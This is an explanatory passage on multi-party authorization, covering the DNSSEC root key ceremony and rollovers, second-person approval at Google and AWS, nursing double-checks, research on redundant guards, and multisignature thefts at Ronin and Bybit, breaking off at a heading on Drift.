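| Safe room | The administrator and the witness | 0.25% |
| Two safes | One of two controllers for each safe | 0.95% |
| HSM | Three of seven crypto officers | 0.38% |
| All of them | Seven people | About 1 in 11 million |

The result depends on how many people could fill the first two roles. With four qualified administrators and four qualified witnesses, a conspirator has more candidates to choose from, so the chance rises to about 1 in 800,000, slightly worse than IANA's figure.

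The assumption of independence matters more. Multiplying the three percentages is correct only if one person's dishonesty doesn't make another's more likely, but the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers serve the same organisation. If one order or threat made all four cooperate, the remaining protection would be the outside officers, and the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 1 in 270. The officers provide much more of the protection than their numbers suggest. The calculation also covers only deliberate dishonesty.

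### Two sites and seven recovery shareholders

IANA created the first KSK in Culpeper, Virginia, on 16 June 2010 and copied it to a second site in El Segundo, California, on 12 July. Each site has its own HSMs, safes and group of seven officers, and each normally hosts two ceremonies a year. If a fire destroyed one site, the other could continue signing. The second copy also gives a thief a choice of targets, because the sites form a 1-of-2 rule in which three officers at either site are enough.

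A third group of seven, the recovery key shareholders, has no part in an ordinary ceremony but would be needed if all the HSMs failed. Each site stores encrypted backups of the KSK in its equipment safe. The key that decrypts them is split into seven shares, any five of which can recover it, as in Shamir's scheme. To reach the backups, the shareholders would also need an administrator, a witness and a controller for that safe. A burglar who stole a backup could not read it without five shares.

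Under a 5-of-7 rule, three missing shares block recovery, so once a year IANA asks every shareholder to prove that they still have their share. People also retire or leave their roles, and between May 2022 and February 2025 IANA replaced officers or shareholders 13 times. In April 2024 it issued new cards to the shareholders.

Those new cards came just before a change of hardware. In 2024 IANA, which had been using Keyper HSMs, introduced Luna HSMs from a different vendor, Thales. A Keyper backs up the KSK by exporting it in encrypted form to smart cards, whereas a Luna copies it to a special backup HSM, protected by what Thales calls a domain key.

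After this change, IANA still requires five of seven holders. Its current practice statement (eighth edition, 14 April 2025) applies this rule to both the old recovery key and the new domain key. IANA's policy of 3 October 2025 confirms the rule and still requires the shareholders to be independent of IANA, ICANN and Verisign. Under the practice statement, only recovery shareholders count for the old key, but IANA accepts either shareholders or crypto officers for the domain key, so the new system appears to separate the two groups less strictly.

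The required protection against physical attack also changed. IANA's policy requires the highest of four security levels for devices tested under the older US standard, FIPS 140-2. Under its successor, FIPS 140-3, the policy accepts the third level and allows devices whose certification is still under way. This change may matter more than the recovery rule if someone steals an HSM, because the device contains the whole key.

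### What the ceremony leaves to trust

The crypto officers do not inspect the contents of the root zone. To change the servers for a top-level domain such as .org, its manager submits a request to IANA, which checks it and passes it to Verisign. Verisign updates the root zone and signs it with the ZSK without involving the officers, who may have approved that key months earlier. If a false request to redirect .org to an attacker's servers got past both organisations, the change would receive a valid signature. The ceremony divides possession of the KSK and the authority to use it, but other people decide what the root zone should contain.

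Someone at Verisign who could misuse the ZSK could also forge root data directly. IANA prohibits anyone from having a role in access to both the ZSK and the KSK, so the same insider should not be able to attack both. If Verisign discovered that its ZSK had been stolen, it could stop publishing the KSK signatures that cover it. Those already published would expire within 21 days, but the thief could use the key against resolvers until then.

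The officers' power to stop IANA is also weaker than a 3-of-7 rule suggests. Their cards stay in metal boxes in IANA's building, and the officers take home only the keys to the boxes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open if the officers are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. Staff must film the drilling and sign statements about it. An administrator, a witness and two safe controllers could physically do the same without an emergency, but the officers would discover the damaged boxes at the next ceremony at the latest. The rule therefore mainly ensures that misuse by IANA leaves evidence. The recovery shareholders are in a stronger position because they hold pieces of a cryptographic key, which IANA can't replace by drilling open a box.

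One organisation, IANA, also sets most of the conditions. It writes the scripts, runs both sites and keeps the lists of officers and shareholders. The committee that controls the practice statement consists of IANA and ICANN representatives, and it can put urgent amendments into effect as soon as it publishes them.

The public elements of the ceremony partly address this. Anyone can watch the recordings or ask to attend. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page links to the records and to independent audit reports, and the auditors are not allowed to take part in controlling either key. IANA also publishes the source code of the laptop's operating system in a form that outsiders can compile into an identical disc image. They can compare its hash with the one in the ceremony's records, which would expose a secretly altered disc. The root zone is public, so someone would probably soon notice a false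 entry that Verisign sent to everyone, but a forged answer sent to a single victim could go unnoticed for a long time.

None of this helps if a government closes the sites. The officer writing for APNIC points out that both are in the United States and that government action could prevent representatives from other countries from doing their job, and raises the possibility of facilities near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. A foreign site would make such a lockout less likely, but if it had the same design, it would add another place where three officers are enough to use the key.

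A US government consultation in 2008, before the root was signed, included a diagram of a more radical design. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6* divides the KSK among several organisations called root key operators. Each would hold a share, and all or some of them would act together to sign. This would have removed the single operator as well as the single officer, but several organisations would have had to keep secure facilities and coordinate every signature. ICANN and Verisign instead adopted a system in which the outsiders supervise one operator.

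### When the key was hard to use

The signing ceremonies have come closer to locking IANA out of the key than to any known misuse of it. In February 2020 a lock on one of the safes failed, which delayed ceremony 40 by two days, according to APNIC. IANA held the ceremony on Sunday, 16 February. Having two controllers for each safe did not help, because both depended on the same lock. The delay did no harm because the ceremony was to sign keys for the quarter that began on 1 April, more than six weeks later.

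The pandemic then prevented officers from travelling to either site. Having a second site helps when a fire or flood closes one, but not when travel is restricted worldwide. On 7 April 2020 IANA revised its policy and its disaster procedure to allow signatures much further in advance. On 23 April, at ceremony 41, it signed the keys for three quarters at once, up to the end of March 2021. Ceremony 42, on 11 February 2021, covered the rest of that year. It was the only ceremony between ceremony 41 and the one on 14 October 2021, a period in which IANA would normally have held about five. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that participants attended remotely and that normal in-person ceremonies did not resume until 2022.

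An officer who attends by video cannot turn a key. IANA's procedure lets these officers send their keys in tamper-evident packages if time allows, so that staff can open the boxes without drilling. Officers can still withhold consent by refusing to send a key. But they have to judge the ceremony over video, and they cannot take their cards and leave if something looks wrong.

Signing in advance also means that the officers approve signatures long before they are used. Normally no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future, but some of those made in April 2020 had to expire almost a year later. IANA's policy is to keep such signatures in secure storage and release them to Verisign only when they come within the usual limit. Both organisations and their executives must consent to the plan. The officers cannot withdraw their approval once the HSM has signed. If they learned of a problem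 with one of the keys before the signatures were used, they would have to rely on IANA and Verisign to discard the file.

If both sites are inaccessible, the disaster procedure allows staff to generate a temporary KSK in an HSM elsewhere. They could sign with it on the same day, but resolvers would not trust the new key because the old one would not have signed it. Resolver operators would have to install the new key by hand or through a software update. This makes losing access to the root key much harder to repair than losing one charity trustee's signature.

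Hardware caused another setback. IANA generated a new KSK on 27 April 2023 and copied it to the second site in July. According to Wessels and Arends, the key would have outlived the vendor's support for the HSMs, so IANA abandoned it before it signed anything. The officers and controllers had all done their jobs, but both sites depended on the same product line, so the end of support affected every copy of the key. IANA bought devices from another vendor and generated a replacement key on 26 April 2024.

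### Replacing the key in 2018 and 2026

Replacing the KSK, called a rollover, is difficult because resolvers worldwide store a copy of it. IANA cannot update these resolvers and has no complete list of them, so it publishes the new key in the root zone with a signature from the old one. A resolver that follows the automatic procedure starts to trust the new key after seeing it there for 30 days. Later the new key takes over the signing, and IANA marks the old one as revoked. Some software, including PowerDNS Recursor, does not use this procedure, so its users depend on software updates or have to add the key themselves.

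IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the history of each key.

| Key | Generated | In use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | 16 June 2010 | 15 July 2010 to 11 October 2018 | Revoked in January 2019 |
| KSK-2017 | 27 October 2016 | 11 October 2018 to 11 October 2026 | Still trusted, revocation planned for 11 January 2027 |
| KSK-2023 | 27 April 2023 | Never | Abandoned |
| KSK-2024 | 26 April 2024 | Since 11 October 2026 | Active |

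ICANN scheduled the first rollover for 11 October 2017. A few months earlier, some resolvers had started to report to the root servers which keys they trusted. The reports were confusing. Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used, and others seemed to have the new key at one time and only the old one at another. ICANN postponed the rollover by a year and used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators who had not updated their systems.

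The first rollover of the root key signing key (KSK) took place on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no sign that a significant number of users had lasting problems. The few issues were well below the level at which ICANN would have considered going back to the old key.

IANA then planned a rollover every three years, but the next one took eight. Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, attributes the delay to the travel restrictions of 2020 and 2021 and to the abandoned key. KSK-2017 therefore stayed in use much longer than the five years IANA's policy assumes in setting the required strength of a key. There is no indication that anyone broke it. But if signers cannot meet, they cannot replace a key on time, so a lockout can gradually weaken protection against theft as well.

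KSK-2024 appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Before the switch, two measurements differed widely on how many systems were ready. Wessels and Arends used resolvers' own reports, and more than 95% of the resolvers that reported had the new key after about 500 days. This method counts a resolver with millions of users the same as one on a single laptop and misses resolvers that send no reports.

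APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) tried to count users instead. Tests placed in online advertisements made people's browsers look up specially constructed names. Resolvers that support the test answer some of these names and return an error for others, depending on which keys they trust. In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users whose resolvers check signatures appeared to have the new key. After APNIC added another lookup to make the test more precise, the figure fell from 17% to 12%. Another 7% gave a clear signal that their resolver did not trust the new key, and the rest were inconclusive. APNIC considered the results improbable. An error prompts the user's computer to try another resolver, so the final answer may come from a resolver other than the one being tested.

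IANA switched to KSK-2024 as planned on 11 October 2026, at 14:00 UTC. According to a summary by Japan's domain registry, JPRS, in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN said on 15 October that the rollover was complete but that it had received reports of some affected systems. It was still monitoring the situation and examining whether the rollover was responsible. If 7% of users behind resolvers that check signatures had still lacked the new key in October, they would have lost access to practically every website at once, which would have been hard to describe as a problem with some systems. Either many operators updated their resolvers during the summer or, more likely, APNIC's test overstated the problem, as the 2017 reports had.

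The old key remains trusted until its revocation on 11 January 2027, and IANA plans to remove it from the root zone on 22 March. After KSK-2010, an earlier key, was revoked, signals that resolvers still relied on it declined at first and then increased again, and in July 2026 about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still listed it. From January, resolvers that follow the procedure will trust only KSK-2024 until IANA has introduced a successor. If someone stole KSK-2024 before then, there would be no trusted spare to switch to. IANA's plan to publish each future key about two years before its first use reduces this risk, but IANA will generate each key only after the previous rollover.

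The present KSK is an RSA key, but the next will probably use ECDSA, which produces much smaller signatures. Under ICANN's proposal, both kinds of key would be in the root zone for about two years. To keep the combined answers small enough for ordinary DNS messages, Verisign would shorten its RSA zone signing key (ZSK) from 2048 to 1536 bits. According to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026), four of the 12 submissions objected to parts of the plan, and some estimated that the shorter key would reduce the ZSK's strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. ICANN replied that each ZSK is used for only about 110 days, which is too short for an attack with present computers. It decided to proceed and expects to be ready for the first phase in the second quarter of 2027. The method will have to change again later, because neither RSA nor ECDSA would withstand a large quantum computer.

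The transition will also rely on signatures made in advance. At each ceremony, IANA already produces several alternative responses for Verisign, so that the root can move to the next phase, stay in the current one or go back. Some commenters worried that someone might reuse an old response after the root had moved on, and one called the practice "cryptographic stockpiling". ICANN's security advisory committee supported it as a safety valve. It allows the root to go back quickly without flying three officers to Virginia or California. But the officers will have approved all the alternatives, and ICANN and Verisign will decide which one is used.

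## Requiring a second person's approval inside an organisation

Multi-party authorization is a rule that a sensitive action runs only after someone other than the requester has approved that exact action. Banks and auditors call this the four-eyes principle. IANA plans each use of the root key weeks in advance, and everyone at the ceremony follows a script. Most organisations want a second person's approval for far more ordinary actions, such as changing a server's settings or opening a customer's records, often within minutes.

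In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask engineers to imagine how much damage they could do to their employer on purpose or with one typing error. Requiring a second person's approval makes both kinds of damage less likely. An outside attacker who has taken over one employee's account must also take over another's, or write a malicious change that passes review.

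### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer wants to send a new configuration file to a company's web servers. The engineer could log in to each server and edit the file by hand, but that login would also let them read data or shut the server down, so a second person approving it could not know what the engineer would do. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend narrow commands, such as one that does nothing except accept a configuration file, check it and restart the server.

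The request specifies the command, the file and the ticket that explains why the change is needed. Software can check part of this explanation. For example, if a support worker asks to see a customer's payment details, the system can confirm that the customer has an open case.

The approval then has to apply to the file's exact contents. If it applied only to the file's name, the engineer could get a harmless version approved and replace it before the servers fetched it. Code review has the same weakness if an approval remains valid after the author adds more lines. Tying the approval to a hash of the file lets the servers reject a changed file. But a hash cannot help if the approved file is a script that downloads further instructions when it runs. Its author can change what it does without changing the script itself, so a careful reviewer should refuse it.

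The approver has to understand the request and be free to refuse it. A teammate is more likely than a stranger to notice that a change makes no sense, but may find it harder to refuse a friend. Barrett and colleagues consider the system of little value if people can't say no, and warn that an engineer might not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer such cases to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a sample of approvals.

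A second approval also gives no protection if the requester controls the second account, because software counts accounts rather than people. In the approval service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, an administrator of the customer's login system could reset an approver's password and vote in that person's name. Since February 2026, AWS (2026) has sent a six-digit code to the approver's registered email address, and the approver must enter it within ten minutes to vote. This helps only if the administrator cannot read or redirect the email. AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2025), a user guide for its European cloud, also strongly recommends an external login provider, so that the administrator does not control the approvers' passwords.

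Two honest people with separate accounts may still use the same kind of computer. In a large organisation, an attacker who can take over one centrally managed workstation can probably take over a second and approve their own request. Google therefore uses what Barrett and colleagues call three-factor authorization, in which the requester must also confirm the action on a phone with tighter security restrictions. This stops an attacker who controls every workstation but not the phone. It does not replace the second person, because a dishonest employee could confirm their own request.

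Once the approver agrees, the system installs the file on a few servers, checks that they still work and then installs it on the rest. It records who asked, who approved, the ticket and the hash. At Google, both team members and a central group audit such records. Team members know which actions are normal for their colleagues, while the central group can connect odd events in several teams that would each look harmless alone.

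### The emergency override

The approval system itself can fail, for example if a faulty update makes it refuse everyone. Google therefore keeps a "breakglass" mechanism, named after fire alarms behind glass, which bypasses authorization. Anyone who can use it alone can act without a second person's approval. Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, and monitoring every use. For Google's internal network, the mechanism should work only from particular rooms with extra physical security. The team should also test it regularly to check that it will work in an emergency.

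Logs show much less about an override than about a narrow command. They may show that someone opened a session with full access, but a knowledgeable insider can easily hide what they typed. Google's teams therefore review their own overrides, for example at a weekly meeting, where a colleague may notice that someone keeps using the override to reach a resource they don't need. If many people need the override for the same task, the company should provide an ordinary command for it before the override becomes routine and nobody reviews it closely.

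An override can still require two people. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a second person could approve broad access for unusual tasks that have no dedicated command. The approver then knows less about what will happen, but an attacker still needs two people. In AWS's backup service, the approval team is the emergency route. If an attacker or a mistake locks a company out of its account, the team can authorise access to protected backups from another account.

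### Four versions of the rule

People who handle nuclear weapons follow a stricter form of the rule. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes it as having two or more people present wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes. The second person watches the action itself and can intervene, whereas a remote approver sees only a description of it. This suits physical work, which has no hash for an approver to check, but it occupies two people for as long as the work lasts. A small guard force may not have enough staff.

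In two-person code review, the reviewer reads the change before it takes effect. They can take hours over it, run tests and ask for corrections. This is probably the best setting for real scrutiny, because the change is a text that both people can read in full.

AWS's service is closer to a vote. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, a protected operation waits while the approvers receive an email and review the requester, the operation, the account and any comments. They have 24 hours, and not responding counts as a refusal. A team needs at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two. Once the threshold is met, the operation runs automatically with the requester's permissions, which AWS checks again then. The administrator cannot get around the team by replacing its members, because changes to the team need the team's approval.

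AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only a few protected operations, such as opening the backups described above and importing the certificate that a payment system will trust. It advises against using the service for operations that must run immediately.

AI developers have a similar problem with model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed two-party authorization for access to its weights among more than 100 security controls in its 2025 announcement of stronger security measures. According to the accompanying report, a colleague must approve high-privilege access, which then expires automatically. This makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights.

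The security standard Anthropic was implementing covered ordinary employees but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as those who already have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover anyone who could legitimately request access. Requiring a second approval presumably makes theft harder for these insiders too, but Anthropic did not claim that it was enough to stop them.

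| | When the second person acts | What they examine | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear two-person rule | During the action | The other person's conduct | The observer fails to recognise a wrong step |
| Code review | Before the change takes effect | The text of the change | The author alters the text after approval |
| AWS approval team | Within 24 hours of the request | A description of the operation | The requester's comments are misleading |
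| Anthropic's access to weights | Before temporary access begins | A request for access | An approved employee misuses the access |

### Holding a credential or repeating the check

A second person can help prevent theft just by keeping their own credential safe and refusing requests that are obviously wrong.

To catch an honest mistake, the second person has to repeat the check, preferably from the original information. A bookkeeper might notice a forged invoice by looking up the supplier's bank details independently, but not by comparing the invoice with the payment form. Looking up the details takes considerably longer, so people in a hurry tend to only compare the documents.

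Hospitals often require two nurses to verify the patient and the medicine before giving a high-risk drug. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on how consistently nurses follow this rule, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse confirms what the first has already said. Nurses are less likely to check properly when they are interrupted, have a heavy workload, have no second nurse available or believe the check is unnecessary.

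### Whether second checks catch mistakes

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one checker and 2.12 with two. That is 29% fewer errors, but only about one error avoided for every 1,160 double checks. The study's researchers questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically. Double-checking could still be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, ranks checklists and double checks fourth among seven kinds of measure against errors and recommends selective use of double checks.

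Other observational studies are harder to interpret. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found omitted doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions and attributed a 30% reduction in risk to the checks. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let one nurse check drugs that had previously required two nurses. Staff reported four administration errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. With so few errors, the comparison could have missed even a large difference, and incident reports leave out undiscovered mistakes.

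*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, doesn't establish that double-checking reduces errors. Compared with units that double-checked every drug, those that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year. Units with no double checks had only 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If double-checking explained these results, units with no checks should have done at least as badly as those with some. The units probably differed in other ways, perhaps including how willing they were to report errors.

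The intensive care study also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers are associated with fewer errors than one. Most of the review's comparisons did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking by nurses is not effective, although it acknowledges that poor reporting of adherence may explain the result. The more cautious reading seems right, because these studies mostly test a requirement to double-check, which many nurses may not have followed properly.

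Simulations let researchers observe the check itself. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had already occurred when the nurses came to double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake. Resuscitation is unusually stressful, so checks on a quiet ward may work better, but an organisation that asks for approvals during an emergency should not expect them to catch many errors.

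*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes an exercise with eight planted hazards, including expired drugs and a wristband that did not match the patient's record. The participants, who included nurses and doctors, identified or avoided a median of six hazards, but they completed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other items.

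All of this research concerns honest mistakes, so it does not show how well a second approver prevents theft or fraud. Preventing those may depend less on careful checking, because a dishonest employee cannot know in advance whether a colleague will read the request, and the risk of losing their job may be enough to deter them.

### How extra guards can reduce security

Adding more people beyond the second may not make an organisation safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) warned that this could backfire in three ways.

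One is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats all the safeguards. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage, so the accident that destroyed this part cut all of them. In a guard force, the common cause may be an insider, and each additional guard is another person who might help the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan) reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

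The same applies to approvers. Suppose that 5% of employees are dishonest, independently of each other, and that any two approvers can authorise an action. A team of three then has a 0.7% chance of including at least two dishonest members. In a team of 20, the largest that AWS allows, the chance is 26%. The larger team therefore needs a higher threshold to be as safe as the smaller one.

Sagan's next problem is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they know that others are checking too. Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and he suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the crash. This is plausible, although even 100 conscientious reviewers could have missed the error if they all relied on one misleading drawing.

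The last problem is overcompensation, or taking greater risks because the system seems safer. A programmer who relies on the reviewer to find mistakes may test their own work less thoroughly. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers will get around any safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. Colleagues who approve each other's requests unread to save time are bypassing a safeguard in much the same way.

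These effects could be strong or weak. Sagan's illustration of shirking assumes that a single guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In his reply, Bunn instead assumes that each extra guard lowers effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the results, assuming the force succeeds if at least one guard does.

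| Guards | 15 points less per extra guard (Sagan) | 15% less per extra guard (Bunn) | 5% less per extra guard (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The calculation also applies to approvers if any one of them can block a request. Even on Sagan's assumptions, adding a second person helps, and problems begin with the third. Bunn considers his own version more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, so their managers evidently don't believe that guards beyond the first handful are useless. But he stresses that there is no public data on how strong these effects are. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation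 can show that Sagan's mechanisms could produce the result he feared, but not how real guards behave.

Bunn also points out that adding guards can help. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might make them willing to fight. A turncoat among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among 20 would matter much less. A larger force also has enough people to apply the two-person rule. But managers who recruit in a hurry may shorten background checks and training, which would reduce the quality of every additional guard. An organisation that urgently needs more approvers could make the same mistake.

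### Keeping the second check honest

The most direct remedy for primed checks is blind review, in which the second nurse calculates the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer, and then they compare results. The second nurse can't easily shirk, because they have to produce their own answer. Blind review should also catch more slips, though not an error in the prescription that both nurses work from. Most of the medication studies did not establish whether checks were independent, so their disappointing results are weak evidence for or against blind review.

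Rotating the approvers makes it harder for two people to collude or to get used to approving each other's requests. But a new approver knows less about the work, and Google relies on that knowledge when it has teammates review each other's overrides. Organisations can also make a named person responsible for each approval, so nobody can assume someone else has done the checking. Anthropic, for example, assigns particular teams to critical parts of its code, and AWS records each approver's response. Both remedies are sensible responses to shirking and collusion, but none of the studies above tested either.

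Organisations can also plant test cases, such as a request that a careful approver should refuse. The opioid exercise shows that this can measure how many errors people catch, but not that they catch more afterwards. AWS now offers a much simpler test, in which administrators send a trial request to see whether the approvers respond. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends doing so every 90 days. This helps prevent lockout but does not test judgment, because an approver who accepts everything unread would pass.

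Nuclear facilities have the most experience with realistic tests. Mock attackers try to break in, and both sides carry equipment similar to laser-tag guns. Bunn reports that these exercises have been very valuable for exposing weaknesses, which the facilities then fix. However, the guards know when a test is happening, so the tests probably show little about whether guards shirk on an ordinary night. A company that plants false requests can avoid this problem by making them look routine and sending them unannounced.

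## Thefts in which enough valid signatures were obtained

Thefts of digital assets test approvers more severely than planted requests do. They are also unusually well documented, because every blockchain transaction is public and victims often publish what went wrong. In three large thefts, the attackers obtained the required number of valid signatures (five, three and two) without breaking any cryptography.

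These cases show how thresholds fail, but they don't show how often. Thefts soon become public, but a signer who refuses a false request has little reason to announce it. Trail of Bits notes in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that its clients usually keep its preventive assessments confidential, which makes it hard to know how well the assessments work. The largest thefts also attract the most thorough investigations, so the public record probably over-represents patient, well-funded attackers. Investigators blamed North Korean groups for all three thefts.

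### Common custody: Ronin, 2022

Ronin is a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity, and the company Sky Mavis runs much of it. A program called a bridge let players move money between Ronin and Ethereum, a larger blockchain. The bridge paid out a withdrawal once five of nine validators had signed it, and Sky Mavis operated four of the nine.

On 23 March 2022, attackers withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin. Fortune (2022) valued the loss at about $622 million when Ronin disclosed it six days later. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times reprint, puts it at around $540 million at the time of the theft.

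*Back to Building*, Ronin's post-mortem, explains that the attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee and then gained access to the company's four validators. The fifth signature came from a validator run by the Axie DAO, a separate organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had asked the DAO for help with a surge in users, and the DAO had allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

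Under a 5-of-9 rule, approving a withdrawal takes five validators, and so does blocking one. Sky Mavis could do neither alone with four validators, but a fifth allowed it, or anyone who broke into its systems, to do both. No other threshold would have fully solved this problem, because a company that controls five of nine keys can approve withdrawals alone if the threshold is five or lower and block them alone if it is five or higher.

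Raising the threshold to six would have stopped the Ronin theft, since the attackers had only five signatures. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) announced a threshold of eight, which would have required the attackers to obtain three more. But Sky Mavis had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the blockchain. Under an 8-of-9 rule, two such validators would stop every withdrawal, and an outage at Sky Mavis would stop all four of the validators it runs.

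The remedy is separate custody, in which different organisations hold the keys on different systems and none can sign for another. Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause of the attack, and planned to increase it to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100. That explanation is only partly right, because a 51-of-100 rule would have failed in the same way if Sky Mavis had controlled 60 of the validators. Separate custody also takes continuing work, because somebody has to recruit reliable outside organisations, keep them online and check for old permissions like the one the DAO had granted.

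Even validators with different owners may run the same software. The currency exchange Chainflip has now offered an explanation for the theft it suffered in November 2026. The small website Onchain Diary summarizes the company's report in *Chainflip*, which puts the loss at $12.6 million, well above the first estimate. A flaw in a networking library reportedly let the attacker run code on validators' machines and copy their key shares. If so, one shared flaw defeated a threshold of 100 validators.

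### Common display: Bybit, 2025

At Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, the rightful signers approved the theft with their own keys. Bybit kept much of its customers' ether in a reserve account and moved some of it every two or three weeks to an account for daily business. On 21 February 2025, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve one of these transfers. *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), an analysis by the software vendor Curvegrid, describes the rule as 3-of-6. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) confirms that three signatures were needed but does not give the total number of signers.

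All three executives used a web page from Safe, a provider of multisignature wallets. Attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer, as the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) acknowledged, and used it to alter the page. According to Rivas and colleagues, the altered page worked normally for everybody except Bybit. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer, the page sent a different transaction to the signer's device. That transaction replaced the program controlling the account with one written by the attackers, who then took about 401,000 ether.

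The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) officially attributes the theft to North Korea and gives the approximate loss, which was the largest in the industry until the Binance theft of October 2026. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports on the investigation by the forensic firm Sygnia, which found the altered code on all the signers' machines but no sign that the attackers had broken into Bybit's own infrastructure.

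The signing device has its own screen, which should have exposed the substitution. Zhou, as CriptoNoticias reports his account, signed last and checked that the web address was genuine. But his device showed a block of code instead of a clear destination, and he did not examine all of it. Approving data without being able to read it is called blind signing. One field in the false transaction, the operation type, differed from an ordinary transfer. But Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of this unusual type on 14 January, so even a signer who noticed the difference might have accepted it.

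Blind signing was a known problem. Three months before the theft, *DeFi Can't Move Forward Without Clear Signing* (Guillemet, 2024) called it the default way to sign transactions and an existential threat to the industry. Guillemet is the technology chief of Ledger, which sells signing devices, so he had a commercial interest in the subject. But thieves had already taken about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, and the security vendor CertiK says that theft followed the same pattern of a false display.

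If Bybit had required all six signatures, the attackers would still have had to alter only one web page. The additional signers would have seen the same routine transfer on it and the same code on their devices, so they would have had no more reason to refuse than the first three. More signers would have meant more chances for somebody to study the code closely, but if each had, say, an independent 2% chance of recognising the fraud, six would have caught it only 11% of the time, compared with 6% for three. Keeping the keys in separate custody would not have helped either, because nobody stole a key.

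The signers needed a second display that did not depend on Safe's page. Trail of Bits recommends that signers use a separate, secure computer to calculate the transaction's hash and compare it with the one on the signing device. This check resembles the comparison of 32 words at the root key ceremony. It works only if the details of the intended transfer reach the second computer from a source other than Safe's page. If a signer copied them from the altered page, the two hashes could match even though the transaction was false.

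Simplifying what the wallet can do also makes the content visible. Rivas and colleagues point out that signing devices could already show simple transactions readably, but could not translate instructions nested inside other instructions. Bybit mostly needed to send ether and tokens. A wallet that could do nothing else would have let the devices display each transfer in full, and would have had no function for replacing its own program in this way. But Bybit would have had to build and audit a new wallet whenever it wanted to do something else with the funds.

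Rivas and colleagues also suggest automatically checking each transaction against a fixed policy, for example that the reserve account may pay only other Bybit accounts. The check would need to be compulsory, because the attackers submitted the signed transaction to the blockchain themselves and could have bypassed a service that only advised the executives. One way to prevent this is to give the service a required key of its own, but a fault in the service would then stop every transfer.

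Comparing hashes also takes time and concentration, and no transfer is possible while the second computer is out of order. For a few transfers a month, these drawbacks seem minor. heise online's *Biggest theft in history* quotes Zhou as admitting that Bybit should have moved from Safe to a better system.

### Common deception: Drift, 2026

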